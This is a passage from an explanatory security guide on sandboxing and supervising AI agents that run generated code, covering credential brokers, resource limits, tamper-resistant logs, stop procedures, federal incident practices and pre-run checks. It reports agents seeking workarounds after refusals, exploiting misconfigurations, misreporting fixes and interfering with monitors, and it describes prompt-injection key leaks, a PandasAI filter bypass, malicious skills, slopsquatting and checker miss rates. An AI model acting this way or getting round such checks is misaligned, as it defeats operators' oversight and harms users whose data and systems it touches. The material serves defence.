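If a check fails, the broker refuses the request before using the key. For administrative access to another server, CapSeal runs an approved command itself and checks that it has reached the right machine, rather than giving the agent a general connection that would let it run other commands.

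Jin and colleagues compared the CapSeal broker with two arrangements in which the agent held the credentials. When a prompt asked the agent to reveal a web-service key, the key leaked in every trial of both arrangements and in none with CapSeal. Keys for logging into servers didn't leak under any arrangement, so those trials don't show whether CapSeal helps. All the harmless tasks succeeded. CapSeal added about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request.

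An operator can build a broker in two ways. A decrypting proxy can add keys to ordinary web requests, so existing programs keep working, but each sandbox has to trust the proxy's certificate. The operator can instead give the agent a special tool, such as "get monthly sales", and have a service outside the sandbox make the real request. This needs no decryption and allows fewer kinds of request, but someone has to write a tool for each service. Tools are probably the better choice when the code needs only two or three services.

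The broker becomes a valuable target because it holds all the keys. CapSeal's protection assumes that the attacker doesn't control the host's operating system. Anthropic's experience also suggests caution about writing a broker from scratch. The established isolation software it used held up across its products, but a proxy it had built itself failed.

### Misusing access without stealing it

Code that can't read a key may still misuse the access the key gives. In *Caging the Agents*, an attacker who takes over an agent can use the proxy but gets no keys. If the broker adds a key with full rights to any request for the sales service, it becomes a confused deputy, because a script can use it to delete the year's records without seeing the key.

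CapSeal's checks should prevent many such requests, but its experiments don't show how well they work. Jin and colleagues also tried to get agents to use credentials for purposes outside their task, but no attempt succeeded under any arrangement, even when the agent held the key, so the results can't show whether the checks made a difference.

The broker's rules must also reflect what the user is allowed to do. A rule that allows reading customer records might let the script read every customer's record, one permitted request at a time. The permission should specify the customers or report the task concerns, and the service should check it too, because the broker may not be able to interpret every request.

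The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with five other government agencies, gives an example of the risk of broad access. A company gives its purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments. These actions appear in the logs as the trusted agent's normal work, which delays discovery.

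### Scope, lifetime and revocation

Narrow permissions on a credential limit what code can do with it, whether the code steals the credential or only uses it through a broker. Willison recommends that any credentials a coding agent can see belong to non-production accounts with strict spending limits. Someone who stole them could then run up a small bill or damage test data.

Temporary credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen one. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises using them where possible and withdrawing extra access when a task ends, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. If an operator replaces a key every 90 days, a thief could use it for almost three months, whereas a 15-minute token will probably expire before the thief finds a use for it. But for code that is still running, limiting what a credential can access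 matters more than limiting its lifetime, because a script can copy a large customer database in 15 minutes.

An ordinary token works for anyone who has it. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, describes tokens that work only with a separate private key, which has to sign each request. Someone who copies only the token can't use it, even before it expires. The private key should stay outside the sandbox, but code that can request signatures can still misuse the access while it runs.

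How quickly an operator can revoke a credential, or cancel it before it expires, depends on how often services check it. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can exploit systems that check permissions only at start-up. Some services accept a token until it expires without checking whether it has been cancelled, so a cancelled token can keep working for up to its full lifetime. An operator who needs to cut off a run within a minute should either use tokens that last a minute or send every request through a broker that can refuse further requests.

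### Separate identities for agents

Revoking one agent's access is much harder if it shares a key with other agents or uses its owner's login. Cancelling the credential then cuts off every other agent or person using it, so people are slow to do it. Shared credentials also make logs less useful, because the entries don't show which agent acted or whether its owner did.

Cowork gives each session its own limited token, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's login. Anthropic hasn't settled whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of the user, and expects the answer to be a blend. For untrusted code, a sensible blend is to record both the session and the user, and allow only what both are permitted to do. The chart tool shouldn't be able to read a sales region closed to the user who asked for the chart, or get access to payroll just because that user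 manages it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a login can show who the user is without showing that the user authorised a particular action, and concludes that no single type of credential is enough. A strong setup also has to establish which software is running, what it may do for the current task, and which person or agent passed the work on.

Tools for managing agents' identities and delegated credentials are immature. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, placed only two papers in its category for these topics. One argues that a single unverifiable agent undermines verification of every agent after it in the chain. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keys held in hardware and permissions signed by a person, but presents the design as a starting point for a standard. Separate session tokens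 and a broker are available now and don't require such a standard.

The requirements for credentials are:

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| The sandbox contains no credential that the operator hasn't approved for the task | Put decoy keys in the host's environment variables and home folder, start a sandbox as usual and search it. No decoy appears |
| Credentials don't appear in replies, errors or logs | Have the broker use a fake key with a test service that repeats the key in an error message. The key appears nowhere in the script's output, the model's input or the logs |
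| The code can use a credential only for the operations and data its task needs | From a valid session, request a record that belongs to a different task. The broker or the service refuses |
| Access expires at the end of the task or at a stated time, whichever comes first | Keep a copy of a session's token, end the task and try the token from another machine. The service refuses it |
| The operator can revoke one session within a stated time without interrupting others | Run two sessions for the same user and revoke one. It loses access in time, and the other continues |
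| The service's records identify the session and the person behind each action | Have two users' agents each change a test record, then ask someone who has only the logs to say which session and user made each change |

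## How are runs limited, recorded and stopped?

A script with no network access and no credentials can still do harm by filling the disk, using up the memory, or never finishing while other customers wait for their charts. Resource limits prevent this, but each covers only one kind of overuse, so a checklist needs several.

| Limit | What it stops | What to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | Endless calculation | It counts only the time a processor spends working on the run |
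| Elapsed time | Endless waiting | The clock must be outside the sandbox |
| Memory | A run that crowds out its neighbours | Add up all the run's processes. A limit of 2 GB per process lets 50 processes use 100 GB |
| Processes | A program that keeps starting copies of itself | Count per sandbox. If sandboxes share an account and the limit applies to the account, one run can use up another's allowance |
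| Disk | Runaway files | Limit the number of files too, because a disk can run out of entries while it still has space |
| Output size | A script that prints forever | The harness must stop reading at the limit, or it may run out of memory itself |
| Concurrent runs | Too many runs for the host | Set one limit for each customer and another for the whole service |
| Retries | An agent that repeats a failing script all night | Count attempts per task |
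| Model spending | A large bill from repeated calls to the model | Check the budget before each call |

Operators often confuse processor-time limits with elapsed-time limits. Suppose a script checks for a file that never arrives, sleeping for a second between checks. If each check takes a tenth of a millisecond, the script uses 0.36 seconds of processor time in an hour, so a ten-second processor limit would take more than a day to stop it. An elapsed-time limit also counts the time the script spends asleep, so a 60-second limit would stop it after a minute.

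An elapsed-time limit isn't enough by itself, because a program that keeps eight processor cores busy for 60 seconds uses 480 seconds of processor time.

### Many runs and many attempts

A hypothetical service that allows 200 concurrent runs, each capped at 2 GB of memory and 60 seconds, needs at most 200 × 2 = 400 GB of memory for the runs, plus some for the host and the sandboxes. The time cap doesn't affect that total, but it ensures that each run releases its memory within a minute.

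Without the cap on concurrent runs, the other two caps wouldn't protect the host. If 50 requests arrived every second and each ran for the full minute, 3,000 runs would be active at once and could need 6,000 GB.

Most chart scripts will use far less than 2 GB, so the operator could buy 128 GB and rely on average use. This is a reasonable risk when all the scripts belong to one company. In a service with many customers, a few dozen scripts that use a lot of memory could exhaust the host's supply, and the kernel might then kill another customer's run.

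A time cap on each run doesn't limit total running time if the agent can retry indefinitely. When a script times out, the agent can rewrite it and run it for another 60 seconds. In eight hours it could make up to 480 runs without exceeding the cap on any of them. If each rewrite cost 5 cents in model fees, the night would cost $24, or $4,800 if agents in all 200 places did the same.

Retries can also multiply. If the harness tries each script up to three times and the agent writes up to five versions, one request can lead to 15 runs.

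The whole task should have one budget, such as five runs, five minutes and one dollar, and everything the task starts has to draw on it, including any other agents. If the only limit is one minute per run, an agent that hits it can split its work into ten smaller scripts and get ten minutes. That may be a sensible way to do the job, but the operator should decide whether to pay for the extra time.

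The harness should block any model call that could exceed the remaining budget, such as one that could cost 15 cents when only 10 cents remain. A harness that checks the budget only after each call will overspend, especially when several agents make calls at the same time.

### Failing closed

When a run exceeds its memory limit, the kernel may end only one of its processes and leave the others going. The chart could then appear with half the sales missing. To fail closed, the harness has to end the whole run, discard the result and report which limit the run reached. It should do the same when output data is too large, because a shortened sales table can look complete. It can safely shorten an error message if it labels the message as shortened.

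The controls should also fail closed. If the host can't apply the memory limit, the run shouldn't start, and if monitoring stops, the run should stop too. However, a fault in the logging service can then stop every user's run. A small buffer outside the sandbox helps, because the harness can store records there for a few minutes and stop the runs only when the buffer is full.

Stopping a run suddenly can cause damage, for example by leaving a database half updated. The chart tool can throw away an unfinished image, and the shop's agent works on a copy of the repository. For changes to other systems, the operator should use operations that either finish completely or change nothing.

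An agent that is refused an action may look for another way to do the same thing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* argues that such workarounds should be visible and subject to control. The harness can record every refusal and pause the task after, say, three.

### What a log record needs

Someone who investigates a run weeks later may have only the records to work from, because repeating the request may not help. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, which covers a workshop NIST held in May 2026, notes that AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, so incidents are hard to reproduce.

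The record of one chart request might look like this:

| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Requester | User 4821 at customer 77 |
| Agent identity | Session 9f3, owned by the reporting team |
| Model version | The exact release, with the versions of the harness and its standing instructions |
| Code | A hash of each script, and where to find the stored copy |
| Permissions | Read one spreadsheet and write one image, under version 12 of the policy |
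| Connections | None allowed. The first script tried to look up a domain name, and the sandbox refused |
| Limits reached | Elapsed time, on the first attempt |
| Result | The second attempt produced an image, with its size and hash |
| Approvals | None needed. Otherwise, who approved what, and what the prompt showed them |

Each event also needs a time from a reliable clock and a run number that links it to the others.

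A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, so the operator can use it to confirm that a stored script is the one that ran. The hash can't be used to recreate a missing script, and generated code may not exist anywhere else, so the operator has to keep the code too.

The permissions field should show what the agent could do at that moment, which may differ from what someone granted when they installed it. Infosecurity Magazine recommends recording each policy decision, where the agent's inputs came from and when it retrieved them. With these records, the investigator in the chart example could trace the attempted lookup to a planted instruction in the supplier's spreadsheet.

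Coding agents need a fuller history because their tasks are longer. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2* suggests logging a biology agent's original objective, its plan and each revision, and its requests for more access. The same records would help show when the shop's agent drifted from repairing a discount to rewriting the checkout page.

In August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a guide to designing logging for federal agencies. According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026), the guide warns that records can be useless in an incident if they arrive late, lack details, have unreliable timestamps or contain only summaries. CISA also treats the output of AI tools that analyse logs as derived data, not as the authoritative record. An agent's statement that it "fixed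 the test" should likewise not be treated as the authoritative record of what it did.

Standards for recording what agents do are still in their early stages. A NIST report on monitoring deployed AI systems (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes best practices and even terminology as nascent. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed monitoring and evidence collection among areas for future work. NIST may also update its log-management guide, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. For now, operators can start with the fields in the table.

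### Keeping records safe and private

If untrusted code can write to its own log, it can erase the evidence of what it did. Even a harmless script might overwrite the log by mistake, and a log inside the sandbox disappears when the harness deletes the sandbox. The harness, the proxy and the credential broker should send their records to a separate store, where they can add records but not change or delete them. The untrusted code should have no access to that store.

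A hash chain makes later changes to a log easier to detect. Each record includes the hash of the one before it, so if someone edits record 40, its hash no longer matches the one in record 41. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes open-source software that uses this method to let customers check a log their vendor runs. Someone who controlled the whole store could still recalculate every hash or remove the latest records, so the customer has to keep a recent hash somewhere else to detect this. A chain also can't show whether a record was true when the harness wrote it.

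Text that untrusted code adds to logs might imitate a genuine log entry or include instructions for a model that reads the logs. The harness should put this text in a separate, labelled field. No model that reads it should be able to change records or switch off alerts.

Secrets are easier to keep out of the logs if the harness records only a fixed list of fields, because a harness that saves everything will eventually save a password. The record can identify a credential by a reference number, but it should never include the credential's value or a full copy of the environment variables.

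Personal data is hard to keep out of the logs, because the model may copy customers' names from a spreadsheet into the script it writes. The main log can hold user numbers and file hashes, while scripts and prompts go into a separate store with tighter access and earlier deletion. Hashing a phone number doesn't hide it reliably, since someone can hash every possible number and look for a match.

The retention period has to balance privacy against the needs of investigators. Help Net Security gives the US federal baseline as six months of searchable logs and a year of retrievable ones. Ninety days is common, but some incidents in 2026 took nearly that long or longer to discover. For the chart tool, keeping the main log for a year and the scripts for six months seems a reasonable start. The operator also needs a way to suspend deletion during an investigation.

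### Stopping a run

The harness can stop a run in four steps, in an order that puts limiting the damage before investigating it.

1. End the processes. The harness stops accepting actions from the model, so that it can't start another script, and then ends everything in the sandbox. Ending only the first process may leave others running. The harness should have the kernel or the virtual machine monitor do this, because a program can ignore a polite request to exit.
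2. Cut the network. The operator removes the sandbox's route out and closes its connections at the proxy. This also contains any process that the first step missed.
3. Revoke the credentials. The operator cancels the session's tokens, its permissions at the broker, and any other key the code could have read.
4. Preserve the evidence. The harness suspends its usual deletion of the sandbox and copies the disk, the scripts and the logs to a restricted store, with a hash of each.

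The first three steps should happen automatically within seconds. Participants in NIST's workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk. A person should also be able to trigger all four steps with one command. The harness can reserve the last step, keeping a copy of the disk, for security alerts and manual stops, because an ordinary timeout doesn't justify it.

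Ending a process destroys whatever it held in memory, which may include the only copy of a program it downloaded. Some sandboxes can freeze all their processes at once, which lets the operator save the memory before ending them. The saved copy may contain passwords, so it needs the same protection as the scripts. If freezing fails, the harness should end the processes anyway, because stopping them quickly matters more than keeping the evidence.

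Stopping the sandbox may not stop all of the agent's work. For example, the shop's agent might have queued a job on a build server, and that job would still run. According to ExecutiveGov, the workshop concluded that isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to several tools and services. The stop procedure should therefore list every place the agent can start work and how to cancel it there.

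These measures lead to six requirements:

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Every run has limits on processor time, elapsed time, memory, processes, disk and output | Run one harmless script that exceeds each limit. The harness ends every run and names the limit |
| All the attempts, scripts and agents in a task share one budget for time, runs and money | Give the agent a task that always fails. Work stops when the first part of the budget runs out |
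| A run stops if its monitoring or logging fails | Switch off the monitor during a run. The run ends within the stated time |
| Someone who has only the records can reconstruct a run | Give an uninvolved colleague the records of a test run and compare their account with what happened |
| Code can't change or delete its records | From inside the sandbox, try to reach the log store. Then try to delete a record with the harness's own credential. Both attempts fail |
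| One command stops a run and keeps the evidence | Stop a script that has started other processes, opened a connection and copied a test token. Nothing runs, no traffic arrives, the token fails and the disk copy is complete |

### The NIST, NSA and CISA practices

In October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, federal guidance that covers many of the same problems. It sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but the agencies say the practices may also apply to those who deploy such agents.

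Under one definition, a control incident is an event in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to one. The definition treats actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, so they don't count as the primary cause of a control incident. This distinction may help people classify incidents later, but a stop procedure shouldn't depend on it, because operators may not know the cause in the first few minutes.

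Much of the first practice overlaps with earlier parts of a checklist for untrusted code. The agencies ask for least privilege, single-use infrastructure where possible, and a strict allowlist with a monitored gateway. They want developers to tell agents the scope of the task, restrict unintended communication between agents, decide in advance how to respond to defined scenarios, and automate enforcement. Developers should also be able to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly, and should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". None of the practice's ten items limits processor time, memory, retries or spending, so an operator still has to add those limits.

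The second practice covers people and procedures, including severity scores for incidents, a channel for outsiders to report problems, and drills. A drill might reveal that the person on call at night doesn't have permission to revoke a key.

The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a summary by lawyers, recommends that organisations monitor the model, the harness, the host and the network, and prevent agents from interfering with monitors or logs. They should also place canaries, which are decoys that reveal when an agent has left its intended bounds. During an incident, they should shut down the affected runs automatically, pause similar agents, and revoke any credentials the agents accessed.

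The organisation should keep evidence of what happened, including actions the system rejected, because these often show what an agent was trying to do. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. Before restarting, the organisation should rebuild from verified copies and check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it.

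The agencies also apply the fail-closed principle. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they call for shutdown policies that cover cases where controls fail, or where monitors break down or show signs of tampering.

### Do the practices leave out identity records?

A co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticises Practice 3.2 in a TechRadar opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* The practice lists the model, harness, host and network as layers to monitor, but omits identity, meaning the accounts, tokens and grants through which an agent acts on other systems. The author values identity records as independent evidence because the agent doesn't write them.

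The criticism seems right about the list, since The National Law Review gives the same four layers. But the document does address identity. The agencies include credential management in basic preparation, limit what agents can access, and call for revoking credentials after an incident. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they also refer to a separate report on protecting identity tokens.

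Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* reports that an expert at BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, considers identity the document's strongest part. That view comes from an article that BeyondTrust sponsored. The document's critics and admirers both sell security services, so the document itself is a better guide than their opinions.

The document's scope explains some of the omission. A laboratory that tests its own agent runs the harness and the host, so it can see most of what the agent does with a credential. A company that uses a vendor's hosted agent may not have logs from either, so its own evidence is in its login system and in the services the agent contacted. Identity records therefore matter most to deployers, who are not the document's main audience.

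Laboratories also need records from the services that accept keys. If an agent copies a key and another program uses it elsewhere, the harness's log won't show that use, but the service that accepted the key may have a record of it. Without that record, a laboratory can revoke the key but can't tell what anyone did with it beforehand. TechRadar notes that the agencies ask organisations to revoke credentials under their own control, so if the key belongs to someone else, the laboratory has to warn the owner quickly.

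An operator who adopts the practices should add identity as a fifth layer by collecting records from every service that accepts the agent's credentials and matching them to the harness's log by session number. Any credential use with no matching action in the log should trigger an alert. The chart tool holds no credentials, so a single entry under its name in the services' records would be enough to trigger one.

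## What can checks on inputs, code and outputs catch?

Logs and stop procedures deal with code that has already started. Checks can refuse a script before it starts, or hold back a bad result before anyone uses it. A harness can apply them in this order:

| Check | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Validate the input | A file of the wrong type or size | An instruction in the form of ordinary text |
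| Parse the code | Text that isn't a valid program | Harmful code that is valid |
| Match rules | Known bad patterns, such as a command that deletes the home folder | The same action in a form that no rule describes |
| Static analysis | Risky paths through the program, such as user text that reaches a database query unchecked | Behaviour that the program settles only while running |
| Check dependencies | Packages that nobody has approved | Harmful code in an approved package |
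| Review by a second model | Actions that don't fit the request, and flaws that no rule describes | Flaws that the model misunderstands |
| Validate the result | Output of the wrong kind, or totals that don't add up | A plausible wrong answer, and any harm the script did along the way |

### Validating inputs and parsing code

The chart tool can accept only real spreadsheets below a certain size and reject any that contain macros, which are small programs inside a document. It can also give the model only the column names and the type of data in each column. The script reads the cells later, inside the sandbox, so an instruction in a cell reaches the model only if the script prints it. A supplier could still plant an instruction in a column name, but the harness can limit names to a few dozen characters.

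Some agents have to read whole documents, and filters that look for planted instructions miss some of them. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a PhD thesis, several layers of defence together cut the attack success rate from 90% to between 15% and 25%. Attackers can still keep trying.

Parsing turns the script's text into a tree that shows its structure. If parsing fails, the harness can return the error to the model without starting a sandbox. Later checks also work better on the tree than on the text, because they can distinguish a function call from a comment that mentions the function.

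### Why lists of forbidden functions fail

A list of banned functions, such as those that delete files or start other programs, works poorly in a flexible language like Python. A script can choose which function to call while it runs, so a filter that reads the code beforehand may not detect what the script will do. Many functions have overlapping effects, and the libraries that load spreadsheets and save images need access to files. New versions of those libraries also add functions that did not exist when the list was written. Blocking every feature that causes these problems would stop most useful packages from running.

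NVIDIA's red team found this problem in an internal data-analysis tool that used PandasAI, an open-source library that turns questions about data into Python and runs it. PandasAI filtered the generated code to remove dangerous operations, but the code ran without a sandbox. The team showed that a crafted question could get past the filter and run commands on the machine.

The repairs took a long time. An outside researcher had publicly reported the initial issue in April 2023. NVIDIA reported further problems in June 2024, and the maintainers released changes that addressed its demonstration in July. In November NVIDIA sent an updated demonstration that still got past the filter. The public warning, CERT/CC's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025), came out the following February, more than 21 months after the first report. (CERT/CC coordinates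 the disclosure of software flaws.)

The maintainers later added a "security agent" that uses a model to judge whether code is safe, and an extension that runs the code in a container. NVIDIA expects attackers to find ways past the security agent too. The container limits what the code can do even when every filter fails, but developers have to choose to use it because it is an extension.

The chart tool could avoid the problem by not running generated code. The model could fill in a form that names the columns, chart type and title, and trusted software could then draw the chart. The harness can check the form thoroughly because most fields have a short list of allowed values. But the form can't handle requests that its designer didn't expect, and handling those is the main reason to let a model write code.

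### Static analysis

Static analysis examines a program without running it. A simple tool looks for patterns in the code, while a more thorough one traces how data moves through the program.

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compared two widely used tools, Semgrep and CodeQL, with a manual review of 1,080 code samples from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Only 65% of Semgrep's reports and 61% of CodeQL's matched the reviewers' labels. Semgrep's overall results looked close to the reviewers', but its results for individual samples often differed from theirs, which an operator who compares only the totals could miss.

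These tools mostly look for vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that an attacker could exploit later. A script can do harm without containing any, for example by deleting a folder of invoices. And an attacker may never get the chance to exploit a vulnerability in a chart script that runs once in a sandbox.

Looking for vulnerabilities therefore makes more sense for the online shop, where the repaired discount code may run for years and handle customers' orders. For the chart script, it is more useful to look for behaviour that the task doesn't need, such as deleting files or opening connections.

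Static analysis also can't determine whether code does what a business intends. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, say that pattern-based tools miss flaws that depend on who is authorised to do what, or on how several services interact. If the agent's repair let any customer claim the staff discount, a scanner would have no basis for flagging it.

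### Invented packages

Model output sometimes includes instructions to install a package that doesn't exist. The installation usually fails. But anyone with an email address can register an unused name on the main public registries for Python and JavaScript packages, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. If an attacker has registered the invented name, the installer fetches the attacker's code. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

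Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 about 40,000 programming questions. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist at the time. An earlier study of models from 2024 found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. The one open-weight model in the newer test did about as well as the others.

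The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' models. Such registrations seem rare so far. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (roughly 1%), and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had belonged to malicious packages before the registries removed them. Churilov didn't test agents that can look packages up, which may invent fewer names.

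Smaller models invent packages much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models in four programming languages and found that all of them invented packages. Larger models had rates 16 to 21 percentage points lower than smaller models in the same family. A DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 39% of the packages it named.

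How often a model invents packages also depends on the request. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own machine. The models invented packages at rates of 0% to 10% on routine tasks, but 40% to 73% on prompts designed to provoke invented names.

A harness can look up each package in the registry before installing it, but this blocks only the invented names that would have failed to install anyway. It accepts the ones that an attacker has registered. Raj and Sahu therefore add a classifier that judges each package by its name and its registry entry. Their detector also has to handle real packages that have one name in the registry and another in code, such as `opencv-python`, which is imported as `cv2`. Churilov's earlier figures were too high partly because they counted correct code of this kind as invented.

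An allowlist is more reliable because nobody has to judge a package in the middle of a run. For the shop, it would have three parts:

1. Approval. The installer can reach only the company's own collection of approved packages. An invented name isn't in the collection, so the installation fails whoever has registered that name elsewhere.
2. Pinning. The project lists an exact version of every package, including the packages that other packages need. If an attacker takes over a genuine package and publishes a harmful update, the project keeps using the old version.
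3. Verification. The installer compares the hash of each file it downloads with the hash on the list, and refuses the file if they differ.

The agent must not be able to edit the package allowlist. Someone also has to update the pinned versions regularly to get security fixes. The allowlist doesn't protect against a package that was already harmful when it was approved, so someone should review each package before approving it.

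Models can help with that step. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which GPT-4 detected malicious JavaScript packages with an F1 score of 97%. F1 combines the share of malicious packages that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Filtering the packages beforehand reduced the analysis work by 78%.

Agents also install skills, which are reusable sets of instructions, code or both. The survey *SoK: Agentic Skills* describes a campaign that put nearly 1,200 malicious skills into a major marketplace and stole keys, cryptocurrency wallets and browser credentials. Some skills are plain text, so a scanner that looks for dangerous code would find nothing in them. Operators should approve, pin and verify skills the same way as packages.

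### Review by a second model

A second model can look for flaws that no rule describes. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 265 real changes to software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Nearly all of these changes had accidentally introduced a vulnerability, and a few had failed to fix one. The best model found 78.1% of the vulnerabilities, the worst found 32.5%, and all eight missed the same 23.

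A finding counted only if it explained the cause of the vulnerability. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in the right file but gave the wrong explanation. A developer who followed up such a report might discover the real flaw or might fix the wrong thing. The models found about seven in ten vulnerabilities when the cause was in a single file, but fewer than four in ten when it was spread over five or more files.

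AI reviewers are improving quickly. OpenAI's GPT-6 sol found 58 vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found. Adding security software around the model didn't always help. OpenAI's plugin lowered GPT-5.6 sol's score by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because more reviews reported no vulnerabilities. Anthropic's plugin raised Claude Opus 5.5's score by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, at about ten times the cost.

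Results were lower on Airbnb's own code. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, who work there, tested three models on vulnerabilities that the company had already found and fixed. The best model at reviewing individual changes caught 57% of 40 vulnerabilities, and the best at searching the whole repository caught 69% of 49. With samples this small, the true rates could be about 15 percentage points higher or lower. Neither study shows how well a model would spot code that someone had deliberately written to look harmless.

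Model reviewers also raise false alarms, which Yang and colleagues didn't measure. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often reject correct code, and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 agents agreed on a vulnerability in OpenSSL that didn't exist, though some were assigned to challenge it. A single practical test showed they were wrong. An operator who doubts a finding may therefore learn more from a test than from another reviewer.

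If the same family of models writes and reviews the code, the reviewer may share the writer's blind spots. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which generally favours automated review, suggests using different models and accepting code only if all of them agree. Because one objection blocks a change, this rule should reduce missed flaws and increase false alarms.

The code under review can also contain instructions aimed at the reviewer. One defence is to limit what the reviewer reads. According to *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*, Anthropic's automated checker doesn't receive the results of the agent's actions, so text planted in a file or web page can't influence it that way. But the checker also misses results that would show the next action is dangerous, such as a file listing full of someone else's work.

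A full review is too slow for the chart tool, whose scripts finish in seconds. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the fastest model took 1.4 minutes per change on average, and the slowest took more than 20. The developer can wait a few minutes for a review before accepting the shop's repair.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when harmful scripts are rare. Suppose a service runs 100,000 scripts, 100 of them harmful, and its detector catches 95% of the harmful scripts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 95 harmful scripts and 999 harmless ones.

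- Of the 100 harmful scripts, it catches 95 and misses 5.
- Of the 99,900 harmless scripts, it wrongly flags 999.
- It raises 95 + 999 = 1,094 alarms, and 95 of them, or about 9%, are right.

If a person spent five minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all would take about 91 hours, and roughly ten of every eleven would be false. People would probably stop reading the alarms, as they do with approval prompts.

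Catching more of the harmful scripts barely changes the share of alarms that are correct. If the detector caught 99% of them, it would raise 1,098 alarms, and still only about 9% would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would leave about 195 alarms, nearly half of them correct.

The usual way to cut false alarms is to have a slower, more careful check review everything that a quick one flags. Anthropic's checker works this way. gu-log (2026), a website that relayed the company's figures, reports that the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions, and the two stages together flagged 0.4%. But the share of simulated data thefts that got through rose from 1.8% to 5.7%, because the second stage cleared some actions that the first had rightly flagged.

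Error rates also depend on the test cases. Anthropic reported that its checker missed 17% of 52 real cases. besthub.dev's summary of the independent test, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, says that on deliberately ambiguous tasks the checker let through 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 legitimate ones. Operators should measure a detector on their own scripts, since these rates might not hold there.

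The harness's response to an alarm also matters. If it refuses a flagged script and prompts the model for another version, the model has to rewrite 999 harmless scripts, which takes a few seconds each. But repeated rewriting may eventually produce a version that passes the check and does the same harm, so these refusals should count towards the limit that pauses the task.

### The Commit Boundary procedure

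*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* combines several of these checks with a container in a procedure called Commit Boundary:

1. Parse the script, and reject it if parsing fails.
2. Use static analysis to estimate its risk from its system calls, network use and file access. A typical set has 50 to 100 rules.
3. If the risk is above a threshold, block the script or ask a person to approve it.
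4. Run the script in a container with limits on time, memory and network access. If it fails or runs out of time, return an error.
5. Validate the output, and reject it if it fails.
6. Log the code, the result and the risk estimate, then pass the result on.

According to the thesis, the extra delay is 0.3 to 0.8 seconds when the container has to start from scratch. Starting the container takes 0.2 to 0.5 seconds of that, and keeping a few containers ready reduces this part to about 0.05 seconds. The checks themselves therefore add little time, and a user who has already waited for a model to write the script would hardly notice them.

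The procedure makes its log entry in the last step, after every point at which it can reject something, so a blocked script leaves no record. An operator should log each decision as it happens.

No one has separately measured how much harm Commit Boundary prevents. The thesis reports that attack success fell from 53.7% to 12.4% across 847 test scenarios with a package of six defences that includes Commit Boundary. The tests used models from 2024, and the package hasn't been used in production.

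The output check in step 5 should reflect what the user asked for. For the chart, trusted software can add up the sales column and compare the total with the plotted figures, which would catch a script that silently dropped the rows with missing regions. The harness should also request a plain image, since an interactive chart is a web page that can run code in the user's browser, outside the sandbox. For the shop, the harness can run the original tests from a copy that the agent couldn't edit.

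### Is isolation the only reliable control?

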